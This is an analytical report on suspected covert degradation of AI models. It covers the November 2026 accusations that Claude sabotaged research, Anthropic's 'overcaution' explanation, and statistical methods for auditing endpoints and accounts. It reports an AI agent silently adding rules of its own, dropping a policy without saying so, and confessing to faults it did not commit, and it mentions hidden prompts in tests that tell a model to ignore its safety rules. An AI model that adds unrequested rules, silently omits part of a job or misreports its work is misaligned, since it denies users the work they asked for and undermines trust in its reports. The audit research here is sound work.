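Anthropic gave only comparisons for Claude Fable 5.1's false positives. It reported "fewer" than for Fable 5 at launch, which could mean 10% fewer or 90% fewer. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model was more capable, and the safeguards were more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

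Anthropic's October estimate for its distillation safeguards, below 0.1%, is the only one of these figures presented as a false positive rate. Its meaning depends on whether Anthropic counted requests, conversations or accounts. At a rate of 0.1% per account, a provider with ten million honest accounts would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

Someone also has to decide which flags were mistakes, which is hard for reviewers who see only the request. If a provider counted successful appeals instead, a perfectly hidden safeguard would appear to have a false positive rate of zero, because users wouldn't know to appeal.

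Anthropic's charge for refusing help with competing models also applies to mistaken refusals. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens. If Ines pays that price to send a script and a log totaling 20,000 tokens, one refusal costs her 16 cents. An automated agent that sends the same material fifty times would cost her $8. These amounts are small, but Anthropic hasn't published how much it collects from customers it refuses by mistake.

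### The complaints of November 2026

In late November 2026, several developers accused Claude of sabotaging their work. The dispute shows how much customers can establish about suspected hidden interference when their only evidence is their own projects.

The accusations began on 24 November, when Pietro Schirano, the chief executive of MagicPath, who had worked for Anthropic, wrote on X that Claude models used for research would "try to sabotage the work at every stage". According to Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, he meant machine learning research. Schirano had built an add-on called "DoNotSabotage" that passed such work to OpenAI's Astra or Google's Neon. As evidence, he cited his own experience and said that Claude, when confronted, would admit to a mistake without explaining it. Faisal (2026) reports, in *Developers Accuse Claude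 of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research*, that the post was viewed 2.5 million times.

KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) recounts how a developer known as Astropulse, who had been sceptical, tried to test the claim by comparing two versions of his own project. One was a model that Claude had supervised for 24,000 training steps, and the other was a model that Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. He also had Gemini audit his other projects, and it reported "active decisions" by Claude to slow down his tools.

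This is better evidence than an apology, but the number of steps is a poor measure of how much a model has been trained. In each step, a model learns from a batch of examples, and whoever writes the script chooses the batch size. If Claude had chosen 16 examples per step and Neon 96, both models would have seen 384,000 examples. Even with equal batches, one run from each system isn't enough to distinguish sabotage from poorly chosen settings. The audit's weakness is that a model asked to look for sabotage in a large project will find questionable decisions in almost any code. Gemini's findings would mean more if it had also audited other authors' code without being told who wrote it.

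Jake Kozloski, founder of the dating service Keeper AI, made the most specific accusation. He wrote that Claude had "silently added rules" to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had intentionally sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. He posted a timestamped record that, according to Pearl, shows the agent seemingly agreeing to add the race policy, then later removing it without reporting the removal. Some readers were more troubled by the product than by Claude's behaviour.

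If Kozloski's account is accurate, Claude violated its constitution by leaving out part of a job while appearing to do all of it. Keeper would have had good reason to complain, whatever one thinks of its filters. But the record would show only what the model did, not why, so it wouldn't establish that Anthropic had singled out Keeper or changed the model for this kind of request.

As the complaints spread, people began complaining about other things too. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, called the behaviour "terrible" and said it had interrupted his research in set theory. Faisal reports that Sweeney later clarified he meant Anthropic's anti-distillation feature. Another widely shared post cited a system card passage about invisible safeguards. Faisal called the excerpt unverified, but Anthropic had published such a passage in June and removed it within days.

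### Anthropic's reply

Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, answered Schirano on X the next day. He wrote that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", meaning when the model responds to a customer. In a longer post on 27 November, he wrote that Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work, and that since the reversal in June the company's safeguards had either blocked requests visibly or switched models with a notice.

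Arbus thought some of the reports looked like "overcaution", Anthropic's name for Claude's habit of making a rule for itself during a long task and continuing to apply it too rigidly. For example, it might decide early on that a project should avoid sensitive personal data, and hours later follow that rule even when it conflicts with an explicit instruction. He advised users to ask Claude to list the rules it had made and remove the unwanted ones.

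This fits Kozloski's story fairly well but is a less obvious explanation for a slow training run. Arbus added that overcaution isn't specific to machine learning and also occurs in Claude Opus 5.5. According to KIberblick, he meant this as evidence that the special training of the newer Fable 5.2 was not the cause. The comparison is sensible, but he gave no figures for how often either model is overcautious.

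The special training was real, and Anthropic had announced it when it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In a passage quoted in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026), the company said it had limited the model's progress in skills that could most directly speed up AI development. The two skills it named were improving the architecture of large language models and optimising accelerator kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on AI chips. Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5 in these areas, although it is more capable in general. The limit also applies to Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model.

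Anthropic said the training had not affected programming by agents, hardware development or traditional machine learning research, and that the company didn't alter these abilities when serving the model. Separately, a few topics, including kernel development for certain unusual chips, trigger a visible fallback to Opus 5.

A limit trained into the model for everyone isn't differential treatment, but it can still produce the symptoms people complained about. A customer who has watched Fable 5.2 handle difficult software will be puzzled when it does only an ordinary job on a kernel, and most customers don't read launch posts. The limit's boundary is also unclear. As KIberblick points out, Anthropic can't rule out that it affects work users consider ordinary machine learning. Ines's stalled job involves communication between processors, which is not one of the two named skills but is close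 to them.

Outsiders can at least measure a limit that applies to everyone. Breunig notes that Fable 5.2 performs worse than GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, on benchmarks of AI development. The low score is consistent with Anthropic's announcement, but it doesn't show by itself whether the company weakened the model in training or weakens it each time someone runs the test.

Arbus also asked people with complaints to send their session ID, which Claude Code displays on request. Anthropic could then check whether a classifier had flagged the session and which model had answered. This may be the quickest way for customers to get an explanation, but it means relying on the company they suspect.

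### Apologies and missing traces

Breunig thought Anthropic's decision in June had been terrible and blamed it for much of the current distrust. But he found the new accusations unsubstantiated. People had posted screenshots and stories, and he had yet to see anyone release a full trace (the complete record of what an agent read, wrote and ran) or a repeatable experiment. On 28 November, the day after his essay appeared, KIberblick likewise reported that there was no independent investigation that others could follow. Faisal said some developers were trying to reproduce the behaviour.

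Breunig's own experience suggested another explanation. When he ran unusual experiments with Claude, an offhand remark or a question he meant to save for later would lead it to change many settings before the next run without telling him. He then had to find the changes and repeat the experiment. He eventually wrote instructions to base hypotheses on observations and try one thing at a time, with everything else held fixed, which largely solved the problem.

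He has had similar trouble with GPT and GLM, and says it also occurs in models with their guardrails removed. He attributes it to companies training models to follow instructions and carry out tasks without asking many questions, because users complain when an agent keeps asking them. The models therefore fill gaps in the instructions with the usual choice, which is generally fine for a website but works badly for an experiment that nobody has done before. Commenters on the forum Hacker News made a similar observation about Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

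Breunig's account is also an anecdote, but it is more convincing than the accusations because the same fault appeared in products from different companies and mostly disappeared when he gave better instructions. A safeguard meant to frustrate machine learning researchers probably wouldn't stop working when they asked the model to change one thing at a time.

He also explained why Schirano's exchange with Claude proves little. After a long and disappointing session, a model will almost always apologise, even for a good decision. He suggests pretending to be angry after a model has done excellent work and watching it give in.

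A confession from Claude is weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude admits fault in 95% of cases when it has sabotaged something and in 90% of cases when it has made an honest choice that the user dislikes. A user who put the chance of sabotage at 10% before asking should raise it to about 10.5% after a confession. Claude may also have no way of knowing whether it sabotaged the work, because it isn't notified if a provider alters its activations with a steering vector.

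Asking the model can still give the user something to check. Breunig credits the developer Jesse Vincent with the habit of asking a model why it did something odd, which often turns up a forgotten remark from hundreds of lines earlier. If the user then finds that remark in the record, the explanation no longer depends on the model's answer alone.

### Other causes of the same symptoms

Models also fail at research for ordinary reasons. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own employees. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on first attempts and preferred their own work to better work by humans. Developers who expect a leading model to run a research project well may mistake its normal limits for resistance. If Gemini also prefers its own work, it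 is a poor judge of Claude's.

Chance produces some convincing cases too. If a model fails 20% of the time and 100,000 people each give it five unrelated tasks, about 670 of them will see it fail at least four. Each of them has a striking story, and the rest have little reason to post anything. Bad luck can also accumulate within a single project, because an early mistake affects everything built on it.

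Faults in a provider's servers can be harder to tell from targeting. In a postmortem published in September 2025, Anthropic described three overlapping bugs that had made Claude worse during August and early September. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

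The bug didn't affect users evenly, because the routing was "sticky": once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. In the extreme case, where each customer always stays on the same server, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would give one customer in 125 only bad answers and the other 124 none. After comparing answers with colleagues and finding no one else affected, that customer could reasonably suspect that the company had flagged their account.

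Another of the bugs occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, which made it obvious that something was broken. The users who complained were right that Claude had got worse, but they couldn't have worked out why. Anthropic needed weeks to find the cause, even with full access to its own systems. Its routine tests had missed the decline, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The company also said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, which many users had suspected it of doing.

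Changes to a product can have similar effects without any fault in the model. Developers had been complaining that Claude Code had got worse, and in an April 2026 postmortem Anthropic identified three causes. In March, the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Later that month, it introduced a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so Claude seemed forgetful. In April, it added an instruction to write less, which made the code worse.

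These changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but erratic decline. The second change would have been especially confusing. If Ines took a long lunch while a colleague worked straight through, her assistant would have been forgetful all afternoon and the colleague's would not, even though they used the same model and subscription and asked the same question.

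In an A/B test, a company deliberately gives a new version to a randomly chosen group of users. Users usually stay in the same group for the whole test, so anyone whose group has a worse version gets consistently worse answers. If nobody tells them, this is covert differential treatment, even though the company chose them at random and may not have known that the version was worse.

### What Ines can check

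Some explanations are easy to confirm. Ines can check for a visible safeguard by looking for a refusal or another model's name in the response. She can read the provider's announcements for known limits and incidents. KIberblick points out that Opus 5.5 is about as good as Fable 5.2 for kernel work, so there is little reason to pay extra for Fable 5.2. She can also ask Claude to list the rules it has made for itself, then compare that list with the changes in her files.

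KIberblick also advises users not to rely solely on the agent that built a training run to evaluate it. Ines could measure her job's speed with a separate program and keep the full trace, including the settings of every run. If two of her processors are waiting for each other, she may be able to find the fault from the measurements, whether Claude missed it, forgot it or kept it from her.

That would fix her training job, but it wouldn't settle the accusation. The trace contains the answer she received, but to tell whether the provider weakened it, she would need to know what the same model would normally have answered. She would have to collect many answers to the same questions under conditions she controls and compare them with answers from an unaltered source.

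## Testing whether an endpoint serves the model it claims

The best-developed outside tests compare a service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the same model. Anyone can get a trusted copy of an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights for download. Many companies host these models for customers who lack the hardware to run them. Suppose Ines pays one of these companies to run Qwen3.8-27B, which she uses to write practice sentences in her regional language. If she suspects that the company is serving something cheaper, she can download the real model and compare its answers with the ones she gets from the company.

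An auditor can't just check whether an endpoint's answers are identical to those from a trusted copy of the model. Cai and colleagues made models pick the most likely word every time, which should remove chance, but over 100 queries the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models. Rounding varies slightly with the hardware, the software and the other customers' requests the server is processing at the time. These tiny differences can change one word, which can then alter everything after it.

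Benchmark scores are also an imprecise check. Cai and colleagues found that the full version of Llama-3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, while a quantised copy scored 77.8%. A customer would have to repeat the test many times to detect that difference.

Researchers therefore use a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Its false-alarm rate is how often it flags an honest service, and its power is how often it catches a real difference. Testers usually fix the false-alarm rate, often at 5%, and try to maximize power. At that setting, a test with 5% power is useless because it flags altered services no more often than honest ones.

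### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference between two sets with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two answers to the same prompt from the trusted copy, b and b′ are two answers from the service, and E means the average over many such pairs. The function k measures how alike two answers are, which Gao and colleagues do by counting the positions where both have the same token. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are on average as alike as answers from the same set, so the result is zero apart from chance variation.

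Suppose the answers are one word long. The trusted copy answers "Paris" 80% of the time and "Lyon" 20%, while the service gives each half the time. The probability that two answers match is 0.68 if both come from the trusted copy, 0.5 if both come from the service, and 0.5 if one comes from each. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

With a limited number of answers, chance alone will produce some difference. The tester can pool all the answers, shuffle them into two random groups and recalculate the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give an MMD as large as the original, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

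Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts to continue a snippet of Wikipedia. With an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of the models. It also detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

The test could even detect changes made for a purpose unrelated to its prompts. After the researchers trained a Llama model further on computer code, the test detected a difference in its Wikipedia continuations more than half the time. But it wouldn't detect an adapter that a provider switches on only for flagged requests, because the server would answer the Wikipedia prompts with the adapter off.

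In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints, each an address at which a company serves one model. The endpoints were run by nine companies and all offered versions of Llama. The researchers lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%, so they would have expected less than one flag if every endpoint had served the model it claimed, but the tests flagged 11. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every one. Liang disclosed that he co-founded Together AI, and the researchers shared nothing with the audited companies before publication.

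A flag means the answers differ from those of Meta's published model, but it doesn't show why. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the original's. In three published continuations of a passage about a book of film interviews, its version named the same publisher and year each time, while Meta's did not. A changed setting could cause this even if the model were the same. The difference was still large. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from a different company.

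The test is much weaker when only some of the answers come from a cheaper version. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large model's answers with those of a quantised copy, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than chance. For smaller models, the power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the quantised copy.

### One request per prompt

The rank-based uniformity test runs more of the computation on the tester's own computer. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 prompts to the service once and generate 100 answers to each prompt with the trusted copy. The prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it harder for a provider to recognise the test.

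They then score how unexpected each answer is. At every step, the trusted copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer, so a higher score means a less expected answer. If the service's answer scores higher than 90 of the 100 local ones, its position is 0.9. When the service runs the claimed model, every position from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the 100 positions should be spread evenly. A standard statistic measures how uneven they are:

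ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts, r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest position, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where it would be if the positions were evenly spread. With four prompts, the evenly spread positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the service's positions are 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90, ω² is about 0.02. If they are 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, because another model keeps writing things the claimed model wouldn't, ω² is about 0.61.

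Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from a substitute model from 0 to 100% and averaged each test's statistical power over that range. Their test averaged 64%, 59% and 39% against heavily quantised (4-bit) copies of three small models, while the MMD test averaged 63%, 50% and 21% with the same number of paid answers. Both tests mostly missed the milder 8-bit quantisation, averaging between 4% and 16%.

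The new test did much better against hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules, averaging 86 to 90%. Prompt modification, one of the three methods Anthropic named in June, is therefore detectable in principle. But the hidden instructions in this test changed nearly every answer. An instruction to give only general answers about training pipelines would leave the answers to most everyday questions unchanged, so a test built from everyday questions would probably miss it.

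These tests can also raise false alarms when an honest provider uses different equipment. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on another type of chip, their test raised false alarms 6 to 9% of the time and the MMD test 8 to 14%, although they had set both tests to a false alarm rate of 5%. On one commercial endpoint for the model Mistral, the MMD test flagged every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged 21% of trials.

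### Watching an endpoint over time

A tester who can't get the weights can still compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. The MMD test can do this, but running it every hour for a year would cost about $146 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) cut the cost to 14 cents in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

Some services return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the likeliest next tokens. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone. Suppose an update lowers the probability of a word from 50% to 45%. To have a 90% chance of noticing from the chosen words alone, a tester would need about 2,100 answers from before the update and another 2,100 from after it. If the service returns log-probabilities, the tester can see the word's value fall from −0.69 to −0.80.

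The numbers fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages. The tester sends the letter "x" several times, asks for one token back and repeats this later. The statistic is the average shift per token:

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i before and after, and n is the number of tokens. Shuffling the two groups again shows how large a shift chance alone would produce.

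The researchers tested this on five small open models and 290 slightly altered versions. Given an altered and an unaltered copy, the method gave the altered copy a higher suspicion score 91.5% of the time on average, compared with 67% for the MMD test and 50% for guessing. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA adapters were harder to detect because they change the model far less for the same amount of training. An adapter strong enough to spoil answers would presumably change the model more than the lightly trained ones in this experiment.

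The researchers then watched 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. A false-alarm rate of 5% would have produced about nine false alarms an hour, so they counted only shifts far outside an endpoint's normal fluctuation. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, 34 of them to open-weight models. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, outsiders can't tell how many of the 37 were real. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

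Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for many providers' models, 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. In a March 2025 survey by Cai and colleagues, Anthropic's API was among those that did not.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes from output tokens alone. The tester looks for prompts after which two tokens are exactly tied as the most likely next token. A token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the model's raw score for it and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. If two tokens both score 5.00, they are equally likely at any temperature. If an update raises one of them to 5.01 and T is 0.001, that token becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other, so a tester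 who used to see both will now almost always see only that one.

In the researchers' experiments, this method was nearly as accurate as tracking log-probabilities, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. They found suitable prompts for about 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company had listed a redirect of requests from one Mistral model to a different model. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester couldn't see the first token the model wrote. Leading closed models could present the same problem.

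### Answers that stay unlikely at any temperature

Tests that use a trusted copy have trouble when a provider substitutes only a small share of answers. They also have trouble with honest providers, who run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties or system prompts. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), published in October by researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tried to solve both problems.

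An honest provider's settings shift all the answers together, while partial substitution adds a few odd answers to an otherwise normal batch. The tester sends about 200 prompts, collects one answer to each, and runs the trusted copy over the text to calculate a score for every answer:

z(T) = Σ (s − H) / √(Σ σ²)

For each token in the answer, s is its surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the trusted copy gives it at temperature T. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6. H is the average surprisal of tokens sampled from the trusted copy at that point, and σ² is the variance. The score is roughly how many standard deviations the answer's total surprisal is above the average for the model's own answers.

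The tester then picks the temperature that brings the total of the scores closest to zero. If the provider runs the claimed model, but at a higher temperature than the tester assumed, this step removes the difference. Answers from another model still stand out, because they contain words that the claimed model would rarely choose at any reasonable temperature.

Finally, the tester counts the odd answers, meaning those that score above 3. To set the limit, the tester runs the trusted copy under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings and uses the highest limit that any combination requires. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B the limit was 7, so the test flags an endpoint with 8 or more odd answers out of 200. If the provider substitutes another model for 10% of the answers, about 20 come from that model, and roughly 8 of those must be odd for the test to flag the endpoint. A close relative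 of the claimed model is harder to detect because it produces fewer odd answers.

Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses from commercial endpoints. On 26 honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then simulated dishonest endpoints by mixing in real answers from other models. When 10% of answers were substituted, a test using 200 requests detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor, so Ines could afford to run one every week.

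The three failures all involved the previous release of the Qwen model. On short answers, the test's power was 33% or 42%, depending on who served the older model, and 400 requests raised it to 62% or 71%. On long answers from the developer's own platform, the power was zero and never rose above 7%, even when a quarter of the answers were substitutes. Endpoints that used heavy quantisation also passed on short answers. So a company could save money by replacing a model with its previous release or a compressed copy, and have a fair chance of going undetected.

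Mei and colleagues classified endpoints as "honest" using the providers' own descriptions and a short check of whether the endpoints obeyed the temperature setting. If one of the 26 was secretly substituting a few answers, its low flag rate would mean the test had missed the substitution.

When the researchers calibrated the MMD and rank-based tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither detected 10% substitution. The researchers had adapted both tests themselves and were promoting a rival method, but the result fits what Cai and colleagues found. A test that tolerates more honest variation has to ignore larger differences, so it misses a small share of substituted answers.

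| Test | What the tester needs | Answers per test | Detection | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, and answers from a trusted copy or an earlier date | About 250 | 77% median power against quantised and watermarked versions | Set at 5% in simulations and 1% on live endpoints | Under $1 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text and the model's weights | 100 | 39–64% average power against 4-bit copies, little against 8-bit | Set at 5%, but 6–9% on another chip | 100 short answers, plus 10,000 generated locally |
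| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities and the endpoint's own past | About 10 single tokens | Picks the altered copy 91.5% of the time | Unknown on live endpoints | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Tracking tied tokens | Text and the endpoint's own past | 15 single tokens | Picks the altered copy about 90% of the time | Unknown on live endpoints | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
| API-TAIL | Text and the model's weights | 200 | At least 69% power against 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% on 26 endpoints | Under $0.16, plus 2–8 minutes of computing |

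The detection figures aren't directly comparable, because each group of researchers chose its own models and alterations. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) points out that most of these tests give only a yes-or-no answer and fix the number of requests in advance. It proposes estimating beforehand how many requests an audit will need, so that a tester doesn't treat a negative result from too small a test as evidence that the model is genuine.

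### What testers found at resellers

Substitution seems to happen, at least among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied what it calls shadow APIs, services that claim to offer official models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in countries where the developers don't sell them. The study found 17 such services in the code or text of 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them.

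The researchers audited three popular services, each offering the same eight models. They first used fingerprinting, which asks a model a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 looked like a different model from the one advertised. On two of the services, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model that costs far less to run.

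Four of the 11 are less convincing as evidence of fraud because the closest match was a model that officially costs more than the one advertised. One service charged 7 cents per million input tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its answers looked like those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google sells for 30 cents. A reseller has little reason to substitute a more expensive model at that price. The fingerprinting may not reliably distinguish closely related models.

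Zhang and colleagues checked their results with Model Equality Testing, which agreed with the fingerprints in 40 of 54 comparisons. On endpoints the researchers set up themselves, where they knew which model was running, fingerprinting was correct 96% of the time and Model Equality Testing 88%. Errors of that size could explain a few of the mismatches, but hardly 11 out of 24.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most puzzling case. Its fingerprint matched at all three resellers, and Model Equality Testing found no difference on a set of competition mathematics problems. Yet on questions from a US medical licensing exam, the official version scored 84% and all three resellers' versions scored about 37%. Such similar drops suggest a shared cause, perhaps a different setting or a common supplier, but the researchers didn't identify one. An endpoint can therefore pass a check of the model's identity and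 still give a customer like Ines much worse answers on some subjects.

### The missing reference copy

Zhang and colleagues didn't have the weights for GPT-5 or Gemini, so they compared the resellers with the official APIs. *KBF* (2026) similarly uses a fixed provider on OpenRouter as the reference for each of 16 commercial endpoints. This works when the tester suspects the reseller and trusts the official service. When Ines suspects Anthropic itself of weakening Claude's answers, she has no trusted version to compare them with, and she can't download the weights.

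She could still compare Claude's current answers with its earlier ones, but only if somebody recorded those before the change. Anthropic's hidden safeguard was part of Fable 5 from the day of its release, so no customer could have recorded the model without it. Monitoring would also have needed prompts that resembled frontier AI research, because a tester who sent the letter "x" every hour would have seen a stable model.

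Even where a trusted copy exists, a test covers only the account that runs it. An auditor could send 200 requests to the company that hosts Ines's Qwen model, find no sign of a substituted model and publish that result, even if the company were serving Ines a cheaper version. To detect this, someone would have to compare her account with others, and that comparison doesn't require a trusted copy.

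## Testing whether some users are treated worse than others

Ines can't download Claude, but she can ask a friend with the same subscription to send the same questions. If the provider treats the two of them alike, their answers will be equally good on average, whichever model writes them. They don't need to know how good the answers should be, because each account serves as the other's control. A paired-account audit does this systematically, with accounts that differ in one respect.

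Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) used the same idea in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* to check whether resellers deliver the reasoning effort that customers pay for. They sent each problem to one service twice, once at the paid effort and once at a lower setting, in random order. If the reseller secretly handles both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be the better one. The paid setting would then win seven times in a row less than 1% of the time, so such a run is good evidence that the reseller honours the paid setting. The quickest check took 14 requests. An account audit would vary the customer instead of the setting, and consistently better answers for one customer would be evidence that the provider treats the other worse.

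### Setting up a fair comparison

The auditor first guesses whether the trigger is Ines's account, the text of her script or both. Testing with a friend's account can only expose an account trigger, so the auditor writes each problem in two versions and sends both from both accounts. For example, Ines's script has two processors waiting for each other, and the second version could have two cooks who each hold the pan the other needs.

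If Ines's account does worse than the other account on both versions, the account is the likely trigger. If both accounts do worse on the processor version than on the other version, the wording is the likely trigger, unless the processor version is harder. The auditor can check this by giving both versions to open models on their own computer. If only Ines's account does worse, and only on the processor version, the trigger is probably the combination of account and wording.

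The accounts should match in everything else, including subscription, settings, country and how the auditor reaches the model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered identical questions through their APIs and their chat apps. The apps scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average, and copying the apps' known system prompts into the API didn't close the gap. An auditor who used the app for one account and the API for the other could mistake this difference for unequal treatment.

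One account on each side isn't enough. Ines's account could be worse than her friend's because of a faulty server or a product test, and asking more questions wouldn't rule that out. It is better to create several new accounts and choose at random which ones will acquire the suspected trait, such as a month of questions about training pipelines. With three accounts on each side, there are 20 ways to choose which three get the trait, so those three would have the three worst results by luck one time in 20. With five on each side, the five with the trait would have the five worst results by luck one time in 252.

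Requests should go out at the same time, or in random order close together, so that changes over time don't distort the comparison. Wang and colleagues made every browser wait until all the others had opened a fresh chat and entered the question, then submitted them all within seconds. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), an audit of how models treat start-up founders from different backgrounds, compared four companies' older models with their successors. It measured OpenAI's two models on the same day but the other three companies' older and newer models a year apart, so those three comparisons also include anything else that changed in that year.

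Much shorter gaps between tests can matter too. Zhang and colleagues tested one model at high and low effort on four dates, using the same kind of problem each time. The model was more accurate at high effort by 7 to 26 percentage points, depending on the date. An auditor should therefore repeat the whole comparison on other days before relying on it.

The best tasks have answers that a program can check, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. Zhang and colleagues used puzzles such as Nim, in which players take stones from heaps, and changed the numbers every time so that the service couldn't reuse a stored answer. If a task needs human judgement, the graders should get the answers in shuffled order, without knowing which account each came from.

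The auditor should also choose the main analysis before collecting any data. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which tested for demographic bias in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Without a correction, 36 independent comparisons at the 5% level have an 84% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

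Vohra and Ravikiran also planted disparities of known size to check that their method would find them. An account auditor could do the same by replacing a tenth of one account's answers with answers from a weaker model.

It also helps to compare accounts that should be identical, since the difference between them gives the audit's noise floor. If two ordinary accounts differ by four points, a four-point gap between Ines and her friend is little evidence that they are treated differently. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recommends reporting the noise floor along with the smallest effect the audit could have detected. In that study, the same model's answers differed more between two ways of running it than between patients of different race or sex.

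### How many tasks and how many accounts

A standard formula gives the number of tasks each account needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the shares of tasks that the two accounts solve. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If the model normally solves 80% of the tasks and the provider's interference lowers this to 70%, n is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290. This is more than the 150 or so tasks an attacker would need if they already knew the normal failure rate, because the auditor has to estimate both rates.

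Sending both accounts the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't help tell the accounts apart, so the number needed depends on how often only one succeeds. Suppose the ordinary account alone solves 12% of the tasks and the suspect account alone solves 2%. The overall success rates can still be 80% and 70%, but about 110 tasks are now enough.

The auditor needs many more tasks if the provider degrades only some requests. If it weakens a tenth of them, the suspect account's pass rate falls from 80% to 79%, and the auditor needs about 25,600 tasks per account. This is because the gap is ten times smaller, and the number of tasks needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents per task, the cost for two accounts rises from $29 to $2,560. If the auditor can work out which tenth is affected and send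 only requests of that kind, the number falls back to 290 per account.

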